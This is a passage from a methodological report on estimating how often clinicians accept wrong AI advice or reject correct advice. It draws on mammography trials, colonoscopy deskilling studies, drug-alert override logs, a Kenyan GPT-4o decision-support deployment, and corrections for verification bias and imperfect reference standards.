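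The effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would gain. This seems to conflict with the mammography and aneurysm results, where experience helped, but Yu and colleagues measured the average effect of advice that was mostly close to right. Dratsch and colleagues' three groups would also have looked alike on that measure.

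Skill did not predict the effect of AI either. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the effect of AI on another, because using the same cases for both can create a false relationship. If a radiologist's unaided error rate is unusually high by chance, the second reading of the same cases will tend to be closer to normal, and the AI will seem to have helped a weak reader. When Yu and colleagues deliberately used the same patients for both measurements, a strong but spurious relationship appeared. A hospital that wants to find out which of its radiologists are most affected by wrong advice should likewise measure u and the effect on separate cases.

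### From the study to the clinic

Reader studies need enough cancers to count, so researchers enrich the case set. In real screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, measured what enrichment does by taking 758 old mammograms from a Swedish hospital, half of them from women with cancer, and comparing the original screening decisions with new readings of the same images:

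| Reading | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, no AI | 147 of 379 (39%) | 6 of 379 (1.6%) |
| Reader study, no AI | 72 of 379 (19%) | 124 of 379 (33%) |
| Reader study, with AI | 95 of 379 (25%) | 53 of 379 (14%) |

Nobody told the radiologists in the study how common cancer was, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realized it and became more suspicious. The unaided rate of false recalls was about 20 times higher in the study than in the clinic. An analyst who took u from the study would overestimate the clinical rate by that factor, even before considering the effect of AI.

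The apparent benefit of the AI is also partly an artefact. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues set its threshold to match radiologists in ordinary screening, so it brought overly suspicious readers closer to normal behaviour. In the clinic, where only 1.6% of these healthy women were recalled, there was little excess suspicion to correct. Almost all of the AI's effect came from readers withdrawing positive calls. One reader withdrew 102, 32 of them on women who had cancer, and added only four. Some of these changes are ordinary inconsistency, since the two readings were six weeks apart and people don't agree perfectly with themselves.

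The study radiologists were not the original screeners, and they lacked earlier mammograms and biopsy histories. The lack of earlier mammograms probably affects false alarms more than missed cancers. In most of the research reviewed in *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, earlier mammograms improved specificity but did not change sensitivity.

*The "laboratory" effect* (2008) removes differences between readers by comparing the same nine radiologists in the clinic and in a reader study. In the study, they reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others. They performed better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. A reader study can therefore overstate both the average error and the spread between readers.

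Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, reached a more favorable conclusion with ten Australian readers, each of whom reread about 200 of their own past cases. Agreement with the original reports was 0.72 or 0.73 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) when earlier images were available and 0.69 when they weren't. When five other readers took an identical test twice, agreement between their two readings was only 0.77, so the agreement between test and clinic was quite close to the best that could be expected. Readers performed somewhat better in the test than in the clinic, the opposite of the 2008 result, but part of that improvement probably came from how the cases were chosen. Soh and colleagues aimed for ten cancers that each reader had caught and ten that the same reader had missed, which fixes clinical sensitivity near 50%, and readers could hardly do worse on cancers they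 had already missed.

Agreement on unaided readings doesn't guarantee that people respond to advice in the same way. In practice they also face consequences. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, which would make the acceptance rate for false alarms higher in practice than in the study. Reliance also changes over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, found that radiologists' rejection rate for AI-flagged lung clots fell from 30% to 12% by the second year.

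### What screening programmes measure

Large trials avoid the artificial setting of reader studies. The Swedish MASAI trial randomized 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and also marked suspicious spots. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which count as misses, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier results showed 44% less reading work with AI, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

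This is far better evidence than any reader study for a hospital deciding whether to adopt the workflow, but by itself it is nearly useless for estimating a. When the AI group misses a cancer, the software may have missed it and a single radiologist agreed, or the software may have marked it and the radiologists dismissed the mark. Adding the AI also changed how many people read each exam. The overall miss rate does set an upper limit on a. The workflow missed 19.5% of cancers, so if the software alone would have missed 30%, a could not exceed 0.65 for the cancers in that 30%.

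Germany's PRAIM study comes closer to isolating human error. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software tagged clearly unsuspicious mammograms as "normal". When it rated a mammogram highly suspicious, it showed an alert only if a radiologist had already called the mammogram unsuspicious. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate.

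The software also ran in the background for women whose radiologists didn't use it, so Eisemann and colleagues could count the cancers found despite a "normal" tag in both groups. Radiologists found 20 among the 154,891 women tagged normal in the AI group and 25 among the 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. If the two groups of women were alike, radiologists who could see the tag found roughly 45% fewer of the cancers that the software had missed.

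An omission error would produce that pattern, and the reading times are also consistent with it, with a median of 16 seconds for mammograms tagged normal and 30 for those without a tag. But the counts are so small that the gap is only of borderline statistical significance. Radiologists also chose, case by case, when to open the AI viewer, and women in the AI group were more likely to have a "normal" tag. For 152,970 of the 260,739 women in that group, only one of the two readers used the AI, which would dilute any effect. Nobody knows how many cancers readers missed in each group, so the figures give a ratio of detections but not the value of *a*.

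Radiologists in practice don't always favor the AI's judgment. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of about 55,000 women in which AI acted as a third reader, DOTmed reports that women flagged only by the AI were recalled 4.6% of the time, compared with 14.2% for those flagged by only one radiologist. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* also reports concerns that radiologists agreed too often with the AI's wrong flags and too rarely with its right ones.

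### When unaided skill changes

So far we have treated the baseline u as fixed, but people who work with AI every day may get worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in Polish endoscopists, who search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of colonoscopies without AI in which the endoscopists found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before they were exposed to AI to 22.4% afterward.

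Calculating an error rate from a detection rate requires knowing how many patients had an adenoma. If 40% did, the endoscopists went from missing 29% of those patients to missing 44%. If 60% did, they went from missing 53% to missing 63%. If fewer patients had adenomas in the second period, some of the apparent decline in skill is not real. The main weakness of the design is that the patients before and after were different people and were not randomized, so anything else that changed in the clinics over those months, such as the workload, could have affected the result.

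A Norwegian trial didn't find the decline reported in Poland. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed, an odds ratio of 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish decline works out to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside that interval, so the Norwegian data are evidence against a drop of that size among experienced endoscopists but not against a smaller one.

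The rate for the seven less experienced endoscopists rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, the rates before and after AI use no longer differed. This doesn't rule out a loss of skill from relying on the AI, because trainees should improve over a year or more of practice, and such a loss could cancel that improvement. Three of the seven also did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase.

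If u does drift, an unaided rate measured before a hospital installs the software will be too low a few years later. The value of a for omissions will probably rise too, since a person the AI fails to alert has only their own skill to rely on. The drift could also contaminate the control groups of large studies. In PRAIM, at least 108 of the 119 radiologists read for both groups, so the "unaided" readings came almost entirely from people who also used the AI.

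## Override and acceptance logs from hospital software

Hospital software records far more responses to advice than experiments do. The users are clinicians treating real patients, and wrong advice appears as often as it does in normal use. A log entry usually holds the alert or suggestion, a time stamp and the user's response, and sometimes a reason code picked from a short list. Some hospitals can also link entries to later orders, test results and outcomes. The logs almost never include the right answer, so an analyst can count overrides and acceptances but can't tell which were errors.

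### Why an override is not an error

An override is a recorded decision not to follow the software's advice. If the advice was wrong, overriding it was probably correct and accepting it would have been an error.

The label "override" can be misleading, because a physician who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 drug interaction warnings at a Saudi hospital, where physicians overrode 92.2% of them. The most common reason was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27.1%). Physicians therefore said they were following the software's recommendation in about 60% of the overrides.

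Suppose the labels were reliable. The acceptance rate would still combine responses to right and wrong advice:

acceptance rate = q·P(accept | wrong) + (1 − q)·P(accept | right)

Here q is the share of displayed advice that is wrong, and P(accept | wrong) is the probability that the person accepts a piece of wrong advice. The log supplies only the left side, which leaves one equation with three unknowns. Testing the software separately can supply q, but two unknowns remain. With q = 0.05 and an acceptance rate of 90%, all of these are possible:

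| Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.7% | 90% |
| 50% | 92.1% | 90% |
| 100% | 89.5% | 90% |

Clinicians who catch every error and clinicians who catch none can have the same acceptance rate. The log bounds P(accept | wrong), the probability that clinicians accept wrong advice, only when the acceptance rate is higher than the share of advice that is right or lower than the share that is wrong. For example, if 95 of 100 recommendations are right and clinicians accept 98, they must have accepted at least 3 of the 5 wrong ones.

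The acceptance rate for wrong advice is only a lower bound on *a*, as in the radiology experiment with GPT-4. The log also contains no omission errors, because a missed problem leaves no entry.

### Chart reviews of drug alerts

Researchers were studying overrides of rule-based drug alerts long before language models. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight, Nanji and colleagues, 2014) examined the reasons physicians gave for overriding kidney-related warnings. A stated reason can't establish that the override was right, so other researchers have reviewed the patients' charts.

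In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers checked 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals and judged 68% appropriate. The other 32% is the share of overrides that were inappropriate. To calculate the share of valid alerts that physicians mishandled, the denominator must be all valid alerts, including those they accepted.

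Physicians at the practices received 24,849 alerts over three years and accepted 40% of them. If 32% of all overrides were wrong, as in the reviewed sample, physicians wrongly overrode about 4,700 alerts. That would be 32% of all valid alerts if every accepted alert was valid, but 49% if only half were. Nobody reviewed the accepted alerts, so the data fit either figure. The reviewers also sampled overrides only from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, who may not be typical.

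*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* covers 200 alerts that physicians overrode and 182 that they did not. Of these 382 alerts, 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The sample came from 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the clinically relevant share of all alerts may be higher.

When most alerts are wrong and physicians accept few alerts, a log can show that commission errors (accepting wrong alerts) are uncommon per alert, but it gives no information about how often physicians dismiss a correct one. Suppose that 92 of 100 alerts are wrong and physicians accept 8. They can have accepted at most 8 of the 92 wrong alerts, or about 9%, but anywhere from none to all of the 8 correct ones.

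Reviewers also need to judge the alert and the response separately, as Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) did in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. An interaction warning can be correct even when the physician has a good reason to prescribe both drugs.

### Sepsis and imaging alerts

The logs of machine-learning tools have the same gap. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied a model called COMPOSER in two San Diego emergency departments. The model alerted nurses, who chose responses such as "Will Notify MD Immediately" or "No Infection Suspected". Nurses closed only 5.9% of alerts without choosing a response. After the tool was introduced, the death rate among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier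 trend. The study had no randomized comparison group, so something else may have contributed to the difference.

The nurse's choice of button predicted how soon the patient got antibiotics. For an 80-year-old man with sepsis and typical test scores, Boussina and colleagues' model predicted 7.7 hours from arrival to antibiotics if the nurse chose to notify a physician, and 14.5 hours if the nurse chose "No Infection Suspected". All the patients in this comparison had sepsis, so "No Infection Suspected" was a wrong rejection of a correct alert, unless the sepsis developed later. The share of these patients who got that response would be close to a measure of *b* for the nurses, but Boussina and colleagues report the mix of responses only for all alerts together. They also did not evaluate the effect on patients without sepsis, in whom a false alarm could have led to needless antibiotics, so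 the study provides no estimate of *a*.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the widely used Epic sepsis model in 2023. It also reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 53% when researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Many of its correct alerts therefore probably came after a clinician already suspected sepsis. Clinicians interviewed in *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* said they dismissed alerts for patients they were already evaluating. The log shows these dismissals as rejections, even though the clinician and the software agreed.

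The same ambiguity affects imaging. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis found that radiologists' rejection rate for lung clots fell. This could mean that the software improved, that radiologists learned to trust its correct flags, or that they stopped checking. Only the last explanation would necessarily raise *a*.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The most detailed evidence on how clinicians respond to a deployed language model comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background as they fill in the medical record. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one means moderate concerns, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red pop-up means serious concerns, and the clinician must acknowledge it before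 continuing, but doesn't have to change the plan.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given an AI decision support tool to about half of the clinicians at each clinic. Physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

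These reductions imply that treatment error rates were about 57% without the tool and 49% with it. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* warns that the unusually high baseline and the non-standard scoring may have inflated the benefit. The 57% baseline suggests a stricter definition of error than most risk models use, though a high baseline doesn't by itself inflate a relative reduction. The raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

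For the other clinicians, the software ran silently and logged the warnings it would have shown. Penda could therefore compare how often visits in each group ended with an unresolved red warning, which it called the "left in red" rate. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the warnings appeared to make little difference. An analyst with only the AI group's log could not have made this comparison, and might have credited the warnings for the 60% or more of visits that ended without an unresolved red warning. After Penda made the tool more reliable and coached clinicians to use it, the rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other.

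This comparison shows that the warnings changed what clinicians recorded, but it does not show whether each change was right. Raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits whose final treatment warning was red, 54% of those ending in yellow and 34% of those ending in green. Counting every final red as an error would therefore be wrong about a third of the time, as would counting every final green as a correct decision.

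Penda also told clinicians their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked against colleagues. This seems to have lowered the rates, but a clinician can lower the rate by accepting a wrong warning as easily as a right one. If clinicians accepted more wrong warnings, *a* would rise while Penda's main measure improved.

### Adding a judgement of the advice

Two follow-up studies assessed the advice itself. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians still had to click a button to get advice. Physicians on the panel judged 115 of the AI's responses harmful. Clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of these fully and 42 partly. In another 362 visits, which count toward b, clinicians kept a risky plan although the AI had given helpful guidance.

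The review's conclusion that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice looks too strong. It compares the 58% of harmful recommendations that clinicians at least partly adopted with a figure of 22% for beneficial ones. The 22% seems to be the share of risky first notes that clinicians improved, which required an edit. A harmful recommendation could appear in the final note without any edit if the clinician had already written the same thing. An audit of the cases rated most serious found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment already in the note.

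A randomized trial of the later, automatic version provides a fairer comparison. In Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts. The published flow diagram gives these counts:

| Experts' rating of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
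| Safe and appropriate (918) | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral (40) | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Clinicians at least partly followed 60% of the unsafe advice and 78% of the safe advice, so they distinguished somewhat between the two. But they fully followed about a fifth of each kind. The estimates for bad advice are close to those from the 2024 visits, where clinicians fully adopted 22% of harmful recommendations and at least partly adopted 58%. For this kind of tool, a first estimate of *a* is about 0.2 if only full adoption counts as an error and about 0.6 if partial adoption counts too. The trial had only 42 unsafe outputs, so the higher figure has a 95% interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.73. Neither study measured how often the clinicians would have made the same mistakes unaided.

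Partial adoption matters even more for b. Clinicians ignored 22% of the safe advice, but failed to follow 80% of it in full. The expert panel judged 71.6% of all the clinicians' responses unjustified, and about two-thirds of those involved partial adherence. A risk analyst would have to find out which parts of the advice the clinicians left out before counting the partial responses as errors.

Patient outcomes were inconclusive. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, and the difference could have been due to chance even after adjustment. Most decisions that physicians rate as treatment errors evidently don't lead to a recorded failure in that time.

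### When the click and the decision differ

Clinicians who have seen many false alarms may close the next one without reading it, which looks the same in the log as a considered rejection. If the software records both when the alert appeared and when the clinician closed it, the time between them helps to distinguish the two cases, since half a second is too short to evaluate a drug interaction.

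Sometimes it is uncertain whether an alert was even displayed. During AI Consult's first weeks at Penda, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Alerts were not reliably visible then, and Penda was not yet tracking acknowledgements, so Korom and colleagues could not determine whether the clinician had seen them. The case would add to b if the clinician dismissed the alerts, but it was a software failure if they never appeared.

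Alerts can also arrive too late. Penda found that slow responses delayed the advice, and that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine. In both cases, a log would record the advice as ignored.

Override logs are harder to review when they don't record why physicians overrode alerts. The reviewers in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* needed a "nondecidable" category because the software had not asked physicians for their reasons. Optional ratings are no substitute for reasons because they measure whether clinicians liked the advice. Penda's clinicians also rated only 12.5% of AI Consult's responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive.

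Clinicians who give a reason for overriding an alert often say they will follow up outside it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports 742 overrides of an alert about high blood pressure in kidney disease. In 650 of them, the user said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. An analyst has to check the later record to find out whether they did. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* counts a response only if the alert triggered an action, such as opening a set of orders. This rule excludes a physician who closes the alert and orders the recommended drug from the usual menu, but includes one who opens the order set and orders nothing.

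Repeated alerts distort the denominator of the acceptance rate because one decision can produce several log entries. Suppose the software makes the same wrong recommendation five times during a visit, and the physician rejects it four times and accepts it the fifth. The log shows a 20% acceptance rate, although there was only one decision and it was wrong. Penda's log held 155,450 responses for 20,589 visits in the AI group, or nearly eight per visit. In early testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another.

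Software updates change what the log measures. Penda revised the prompts during the first month, and the share of negative ratings fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to 4–7% later. A rate pooled over the whole period would combine responses to different advice, with different values of *q* and possibly of *a*.

### Turning a log into error data

A hospital could fix most of these problems with a few extra fields:

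- the exact advice, with the version of the model, prompt and alert threshold;
- the times when the advice appeared on screen and when the user responded;
- the user's plan before the advice and the final order, wherever the user entered it;
- an identifier that groups repeated alerts about the same decision;
- an entry for each case that the software checked without raising an alert.

Reason codes are useful but less important, because reviewers can often work out the reason from the orders. No extra field can record what the right action was, so the hospital needs reviewers to judge separate random samples of accepted advice and overrides. They should decide what the right action was before they see the advice or the response.

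Suppose clinicians accept 9,000 recommendations and override 1,000, and reviewers check 300 of each (the numbers are invented):

| Response | Total | Reviewed | Wrong advice in sample | Estimated wrong advice in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,000 | 300 | 6 | 180 |
| Overridden | 1,000 | 300 | 96 | 320 |

The estimated total is 500 wrong recommendations, so q is 0.05, and clinicians accepted 180 of the 500, or 36%. Without scaling up the samples, an analyst would get 6 out of 102, or 6%. If reviewers also find that clinicians replaced 12 of the 96 correctly rejected recommendations with another wrong decision, that adds an estimated 40 errors, and *a* is 220/500, or 0.44.

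Most of the uncertainty comes from the six cases of wrong advice among the accepted recommendations. Based on the 95% interval for that count alone, the acceptance rate for wrong advice could be anywhere from about 21% to 55%. Reviewing 1,200 accepted recommendations instead of 300 would narrow this to roughly 27% to 45%, so extra review time should go to acceptances rather than overrides.

These samples cover only commission errors. To estimate omission errors, reviewers also need a random sample of cases in which the software raised no alert, and that sample has to be large if missed problems are rare. The estimates need a further correction if some patients get more follow-up tests than others. To estimate the unaided rate u, a hospital could run the software silently for some clinicians, as Penda did, and have the same reviewers judge those clinicians' decisions on cases where the hidden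 advice was wrong.

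## How errors are scored when the right answer is uncertain

Reviewing random samples of accepted and overridden advice works only if the reviewers know the right decision. Every error rate depends on a reference standard, the test, follow-up or expert judgement that researchers take as the right answer. With AI advice, analysts use the standard twice, first to decide whether the advice was wrong and then whether the person was. A mistake in the standard can therefore put a case in the wrong denominator as well as miscount an error.

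### Cases that nobody checks

If a clinician overrides an AI that says "no disease", somebody usually orders a test. If the clinician agrees, the patient usually goes home. The result is verification bias, a distortion that arises when people establish the right answer for some decisions more often than for others. Suppose an AI says "no disease" in 10,000 cases (the numbers are invented):

| Clinician's decision | Cases | Followed up | Disease found | Estimated disease in all cases |
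|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 9,800 | 490 | 5 | 100 |
| Overrode the AI | 200 | 200 | 20 | 20 |

The AI was wrong in every case with disease, and the clinician was also wrong if they agreed with it. Follow-up found 25 cases with disease, and clinicians had agreed with the AI in 5 of them, so the naive estimate of *a* is 20%. But the hospital followed up only one in 20 of the agreed cases. Scaling up those 5 gives about 100 missed cases. Adding the 20 cases where clinicians disagreed makes *a* about 100/120, or 83%, so clinicians probably catch one in six of the AI's misses rather than the four in five implied by the naive estimate.

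Begg and Greenes developed the general form of this correction for medical tests. Applied to advice, it is

a = A·x / (A·x + O·y)

A and O are the numbers of agreed and overridden cases, and x and y are the shares of followed-up cases in each group that had disease. The formula assumes that follow-up depends only on what was recorded. If older patients get more follow-up and the record includes age, an analyst can estimate the missed cases separately for each age group and add up the estimates. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for follow-up that depends on the results of three screening tests.

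The assumption fails when clinicians act on something that nobody recorded. A doctor may agree with the AI but ask a patient who looks unwell to come back next week. As *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out, the share of disease among followed-up patients is then itself biased, and that share is what the formula scales up. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe an extension by Zhou in which the analyst supplies the missing information as a ratio: how likely diseased patients are to get follow-up, compared with healthy patients who had the same result. For the agreed cases in the example, the ratio changes the answer a great deal:

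| Follow-up of diseased patients, relative to healthy ones | Missed cases | *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 198 | 91% |
| Equally likely | 100 | 83% |
| Twice as likely | 50 | 72% |
| Five times as likely | 20 | 50% |
| Ten times as likely | 10 | 34% |

The hospital's data are not enough to determine which row is right. The naive 20% is the lowest value consistent with the data, because it would be correct only if none of the other 9,310 agreed patients had the disease.

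Arifin and Yusof analyze data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, only 471 of whom also had the invasive test that settles the diagnosis. The scan's estimated miss rate was 2.5% among those 471 patients, 18.1% after the Begg and Greenes correction, and 28.8% in a model that allowed a patient's chance of having the invasive test to depend on the disease itself.

Only five of the verified patients with a normal heart scan had the disease, and corrections based on so few cases are unstable. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes a hypothetical screening programme of 500 patients in which the corrected sensitivity rises from 77% to 87% when the number of missed cancers found by biopsy falls from two to one. In the paper's simulations, a study of 5,000 patients with 10% verified was about as precise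 as a fully verified study of 100. In the worked example, the five missed cases alone give a 95% interval of about 62% to 92% for *a*, even if the follow-up was random.

LungIMPACT, a UK trial that analyzed 93,326 chest X-rays, has enough follow-up to estimate *a* for lung cancer. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, report that staff could see the AI's output when they wrote their reports, and that experts later reviewed only X-rays on which the AI and the report differed. Of the 558 patients found to have lung cancer, 55 had X-rays that the AI had called normal. The report was also normal for 33 of those 55, so *a* is about 0.60 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.73). The expert review would have found none of the 33, because the AI and the report agreed. Among the 503 patients whose X-rays the AI called abnormal, the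 report was normal for 53, so *b* is about 0.11.

These estimates are rough. Some tumours may not have been visible on the X-ray, and a report counted as abnormal if it mentioned any abnormality, even an enlarged heart. Follow-up also ended about five months after the last X-rays. Cancers in patients whose X-rays had an agreed "normal" reading took a median of 177 days to diagnose, so some were probably still undiscovered when follow-up ended.

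When researchers accept agreement between humans and AI as the right answer without checking it, they distort the human error rate on cases the AI missed much more than the overall human error rate. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three AI products on 3,902 head scans that two radiologists had already read without AI. The researchers counted 3,517 scans as negative without another look because both radiologists and all three products found no bleeding. By this standard, the second radiologist missed 8 of 176 bleeds overall (4.5%) and 2 of the 17 bleeds that the best product missed (12%).

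If 7 of the 3,517 unreviewed scans (0.2%) did show a bleed, the radiologist's overall miss rate would rise to 15/183, or 8%. The miss rate on bleeds that the best product missed, which is the rate to compare with *a*, would rise to 9/24, or 38%. Järlevi and colleagues consider the risk of a clinically significant missed bleed minimal, but even a few small ones would matter for this calculation.

### When the reference standard is wrong

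Checking every case doesn't help much if the check is unreliable. Suppose clinicians make the wrong yes-or-no decision in 1% of cases, and the reference standard is wrong in 3%. A decision counts as an error whenever exactly one of the two is wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the measured error rate is

0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.039

The measured rate is almost four times the true one, and three-quarters of the apparent errors are correct decisions. An analyst who knows the standard's error rate, r, can reverse the calculation:

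true rate = (measured rate − r) / (1 − 2r)

But r has to be known very precisely. If the analyst thinks r is 2.5%, the estimate is 1.5%, and if the analyst thinks it is 3.5%, the estimate is 0.5%.

A 3% error rate is realistic. *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition* reports a recheck of 200 randomly chosen cases from a test set of Japanese medical texts, in which 8 cases (4%) needed at least one correction.

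A 3% error rate in the standard can distort *a* substantially, even though *a* is usually much larger than 3%, because the standard also determines which recommendations count as wrong. Take 10,000 cases with *q* = 0.05, *a* = 0.40 and *b* = 0.02, the values from the first worked example in this report. The standard correctly identifies 485 of the 500 wrong recommendations, but it also labels 285 of the 9,500 right ones as wrong. People made the right decision in about 279 of those 285 cases, and each is counted as accepting wrong advice. People also accepted 194 of the 485 wrong recommendations, so the measured *a* is (194 + 279)/770, or 0.61. With a better AI (*q* = 0.01), it would be 0.84, because right recommendations mislabeled as wrong would outnumber truly wrong ones by about three to one.

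Errors are also often not independent, because the clinician, the AI and the people who set the standard may all look at the same image. If clinicians are wrong on 1% of cases, and the standard is wrong in the same way on all of those cases, the measured error rate is 2%, and every apparent error is a correct decision.

*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews 44 studies of AI that detects a disease around the tips of tooth roots. In 34 of them, the standard was either a person's reading of the same image or something the review could not determine. In one study that used tissue samples as the standard, a single digital X-ray showed only 27% of the lesions. An image-based standard can therefore miss the same lesion as the AI and the dentist, and the case is then scored as the dentist correctly following correct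 advice.

One commercial dental platform had a sensitivity of 92.3% in a study that used two people's reading of the same X-rays as the standard, and 47.9% in a study that used a blinded reading of three-dimensional scans. The studies also differed in size and patients, so the choice of standard may explain only part of the gap.

### When the AI's output becomes part of the standard

Some standards are circular because they include the answers being scored. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticize a study that compared commercial AI software with veterinary radiologists. The study took the majority vote as the right answer, counting the votes of the participating radiologists (fewer than six per case on average) and the AI itself. When the radiologists split evenly, the AI's own vote could make its answer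 count as correct.

Medical records can be circular in a less obvious way. Suppose a researcher takes the discharge diagnosis as the right answer, but the doctor who wrote it had accepted a wrong diagnosis from the AI. The record then matches the AI's advice, so the researcher counts that advice as right. If every accepted error entered the record this way, the measured *a* would be zero no matter how often doctors followed wrong advice.

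Reviewers can also be influenced by seeing the earlier answers. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, 30 UK radiologists audited head scans, with one radiologist judging each case. They looked at each scan before seeing the original report and the AI's marks, which gave them a chance to form their own opinion. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a radiologist reviewed 546 scans on which the AI and the original report differed, and sided with the report in all but two. The AI may have been wrong almost every time, but a reviewer who knows which answer came from a colleague may defer to it, and only a blinded review could rule that out.

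### When experts disagree

Expert panels are the usual standard when no definitive test exists, but the experts often disagree. In the largest comparison that Alkhattab and Bokhary cite, two blinded specialists read 1,717 dental X-rays and disagreed on 22% of the teeth.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, measured how much the choice of standard matters by scoring the same decisions in several ways. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without an AI. The first standard was the labels from a public database. The second was a panel of one radiologist and two residents, who didn't know those labels or the AI's answers. The panel graded 23 of the 50 images as too uncertain to call. The published counts give four values of *a*:

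| Reference standard | Images the AI got wrong | *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Database labels | 15 of 50 | 0.52 |
| Panel, leaving out uncertain images | 6 of 27 | 0.35 |
| Panel, counting uncertain images as healthy | 15 of 50 | 0.46 |
| Panel, counting uncertain images as diseased | 20 of 50 | 0.52 |

The students' answers are the same in every row. How the uncertain images are scored also changes the types of error. Every accepted error was a missed disease when those images were left out, but 247 of the 354 accepted errors were false alarms when they were counted as healthy.

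The panel isn't clearly the better standard. Before discussion, its members' agreement on the full grading scale was only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Baltay and colleagues therefore seem right to claim only that the conclusions changed between two expert standards, not that the panel corrected the database.

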